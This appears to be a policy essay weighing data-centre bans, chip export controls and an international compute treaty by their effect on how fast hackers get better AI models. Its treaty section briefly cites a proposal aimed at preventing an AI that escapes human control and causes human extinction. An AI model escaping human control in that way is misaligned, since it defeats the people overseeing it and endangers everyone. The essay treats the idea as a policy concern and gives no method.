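Former senators Saxby Chambliss, a Georgia Republican, and Kent Conrad, a North Dakota Democrat, think the United States is heading toward outright data centre bans. In *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (Roll Call, 2026), they count more than 300 communities in 44 states with moratoriums or bans. Their best argument is that a ban "does not stop AI from being built". The community that adopts it loses jobs and tax revenue, while China prepares to double its data centre capacity by 2030.

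But China is mainly short of chips, not buildings. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says China has more than enough land and power for every chip it can plausibly make. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that export controls and limited capital leave Chinese laboratories short of compute. The senators' argument also weakens their warning about national security, because if a local ban only moves AI to another American town, American developers lose little and foreign hackers gain nothing.

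Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing. That reply is weaker for hacking, because defenders benefit from having a better model before attackers get one.

### A national limit while chip exports continue

A national construction limit without an export ban has the least certain effect on attackers. By month 24, Chinese developers could be 1.7 months behind where they would have been without the limit, or one month ahead. State hackers elsewhere and criminals who download Chinese models would lose or gain the same amount. Attackers who use American models through an account would notice slower improvement from month 9, and by month 24 the newest model would be 4.5 months behind.

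Much of the displacement would come later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. In the first two years, displaced chips would therefore have to go mostly into sites companies had already planned. If American companies owned those sites, they could keep training on the chips. If this halved the slowdown to 15 per cent while Chinese developers still gained a month, even dependent followers would lose only about ten days, so the limit would have almost no effect on attackers.

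Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, reject data centre bans for a related reason. Their *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that companies blocked from building them would put the money into better algorithms, run those on existing sites, or move abroad. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that training a model equal to OpenAI's GPT-2 once cost about $43,000 and now costs $73. They also call a ban "unilateral disarmament", because nothing would oblige China to follow. They prefer international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to go first.

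The GPT-2 example is less striking than it looks, because the fall in cost took about seven years, at roughly 2.5-fold a year, and part of it came from cheaper hardware. The example also involves reproducing an old model, which is easier than building one better than any that exists. Researchers need compute to find better algorithms too, so a limit would slow some of the work that Leahy and Alfour expect companies to switch to. Leahy and Alfour want to prevent superintelligence, but a limit that failed to do that could still give a hospital three more months to replace old software. Their objection about companies moving abroad is stronger, since a limit that companies can easily evade does little even for the hospital.

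Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry about where the data centres would go. In their financial model of ten countries, the United States is the second most attractive place to build, after the United Arab Emirates. A one-year delay to American projects would drop it to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India, and would cost a typical 100-megawatt site about $550 million of its $10 billion lifetime value. They want democracies to build faster and share the work, so that most of the world's compute stays in countries that will govern it well. They stress that this calls for a larger lead over authoritarian states, not faster AI overall.

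If a limit did push American chips abroad, hackers would probably gain less from chips in Finland than from chips in a country with weak export enforcement. This makes a coalition of democracies a useful backup. But a coalition would not keep new models from attackers. Criminals can download a Chinese model no matter where American companies put their chips, and if Chinese developers depend on American models, faster AI progress in the coalition would help them too. The strongest argument for a coalition is that defenders would also get better models first, which matters more if they use the head start well.

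### A national limit with an export ban

S.4214 combines the two restrictions, so Chinese developers would lose progress whether or not they depend on American models. In the table, the loss is between two and 4.7 months by month 24. It would start small, because developers would keep the chips they already had or rented, and would grow as replacements failed to arrive. Attackers in other countries who rely on downloaded Chinese models would lose the same amount of progress, and those with accounts for American models would see slower progress from month 9.

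The bill would probably slow the home frontier by more than 30 per cent, because it would stop almost all new American compute and prevent companies from moving chips abroad. Growing compute accounts for 45 per cent of progress, by one of the earlier estimates. A 45 per cent slowdown would put the home frontier at about 17.3 at month 24 and dependent followers at 12. Independent followers would still be at 16, so the American lead could fall to little more than a month even with the export ban.

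Purser's critique in Asterisk begins by comparing data centres with nuclear weapons, which need rare materials that governments can control. Data centres need land, electricity, cooling, fibre and chips, and only the chips are easy to withhold. Purser also objects that the bill's definition covers ordinary cloud sites as well as AI ones, and that its export clause would make other countries adopt American labour and environmental priorities before they could buy chips. Purser thinks the United States should not use its narrow and shrinking advantage in chips for that purpose.

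The export clause largely addresses Purser's prediction that companies would build elsewhere, since they could not take American chips with them. It is harder to answer the objection that the clause's conditions would give allies that might have joined an agreement on dangerous AI a reason to look for other suppliers instead. A reader replying to Purser defended the broad list as a way to build a coalition, since it introduces people who worry about jobs or the environment to the risks of AI. That may help the bill's supporters win votes, but it doesn't give a foreign government a reason to comply. Congress could avoid the problem by passing the chip controls separately, as Purser suggests.

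### Chip export controls alone

Of the five policies, only export controls slow followers without slowing the frontier at home. In the table, tighter controls set Chinese developers back two months by month 24, widening the American lead from six months to eight. Criminals and other states' hackers would wait two months longer for each Chinese model, but the American models they use through accounts would not change. The November rule on rented chips may already have begun to produce part of this effect.

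Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that chip exports affect America's lead over China far more than safety rules do. Rules such as mandatory testing might add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8 times. On exports, the post cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China with no smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling, and about twice as much if it sold China advanced chips freely.

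That comparison is persuasive for the mild rules it covers, but a complete halt to construction could cut the American advantage in compute by more than half within a year. People who worry about the American lead therefore have good reason to oppose both unrestricted chip sales and a construction limit on its own.

Purser accepts that the controls preserve the American lead for now but points out that, in the long run, they push China to make its own chips. China makes so few today that this long-run effect still looks some way off, even though the country has put more than $150 billion into the industry since 2014, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

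Governments could also try to limit copying. In Gan's model, a follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises this to 13.5 months, and halving its rate of copying raises it to 14.9. A 10 per cent cut to either adds about 0.6 months. Better security at American laboratories and action against distillation could therefore delay attackers' tools about as much as chip controls of similar strength.

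### An international agreement on compute

An agreement that slowed every country equally would set followers back 4.5 months by month 24 and keep the American lead at six months, whether or not those followers depended on American models. State hackers and criminals everywhere would lose access to the same future improvements.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much stricter version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to prevent an AI that could escape human control and cause human extinction. Their best argument for a treaty is that restraint by one country gains very little time. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. The six-month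 estimate matches the case of independent followers, while Gan's dependent followers would need twice as long.

The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, about a thousandth of the estimated computing power used to train Mythos Preview. Inspectors would monitor runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly exceed the $10^{24}$ limit.

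Sixteen chips are also enough to run a private copy of Kimi K3. Criminals and state hackers could therefore keep using existing open-weight models under the treaty, which deliberately allows people to go on running today's AI. But the treaty would stop them from gaining new abilities from new models. If it took full effect at month 9 of the comparison, followers would stay at 3 instead of reaching 18 by month 24, and defenders would gain 15 months.

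Scher and colleagues accept that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, so a fixed limit would allow stronger and stronger models. They would therefore restrict some AI research as well, and check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They admit that the treaty would require the United States to give up its lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that the treaty lacks political support today.

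Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that countries could police each other's research for decades. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a rogue project with a tenth of the compute could catch up with a leader that had paused in just over two years. Surveillance thorough enough to rule out such a project would itself be dangerous. He still thinks an agreement focused on compute could work for at least a few years. Scher and colleagues could reply that their research limits would slow the rogue project too, and Carlsmith agrees that progress would probably slow during a pause.

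Carlsmith's best argument for trying is that countries may be in a stag hunt, in which each prefers to wait as long as the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. For example, each may prefer to wait if building superintelligence first carries a 50 per cent risk of human extinction but the risk is only 10 per cent when both wait. Carlsmith also warns that limits which democracies adopt and authoritarian states ignore could shift power to the authoritarian states.

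The stag hunt fits hacking less well. A state that secretly builds a better hacking model gains an advantage over its rivals and may face little risk from the model. Gan assumes states face this temptation, so an agreement needs monitoring good enough to make cheating not worth the risk. The agreement also has to leave time to respond. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats at the start of a pause needs 12 months to catch the leader. If it starts cheating a year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7, because compute keeps growing while the official frontier does not advance.

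In Gan's model, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either country by month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8. Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration and assumes that compute doubles every six months. Recent chip sales suggest that it doubles every nine months, which would make an agreement last longer. A treaty that also stopped countries adding chips would prevent the growth in compute that shortens the agreement, so a construction limit could be more useful inside an agreement than on its own.

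According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has published the most detailed plan for such a pause, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. A summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, estimates that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect. Each side could build new data centres in third countries, where its rival could destroy them without starting a war. Carlsmith calculates that a secret project with the remaining 1 per cent would need about four and a half years to match a paused leader.

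A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, since slowing the United States would be a gain in itself. Good inspections would limit what China could achieve by cheating, though they would not remove that motive. A secret project would also be unlikely to publish its weights, so any new hacking tools it produced would help China's own hackers rather than criminals or other states.
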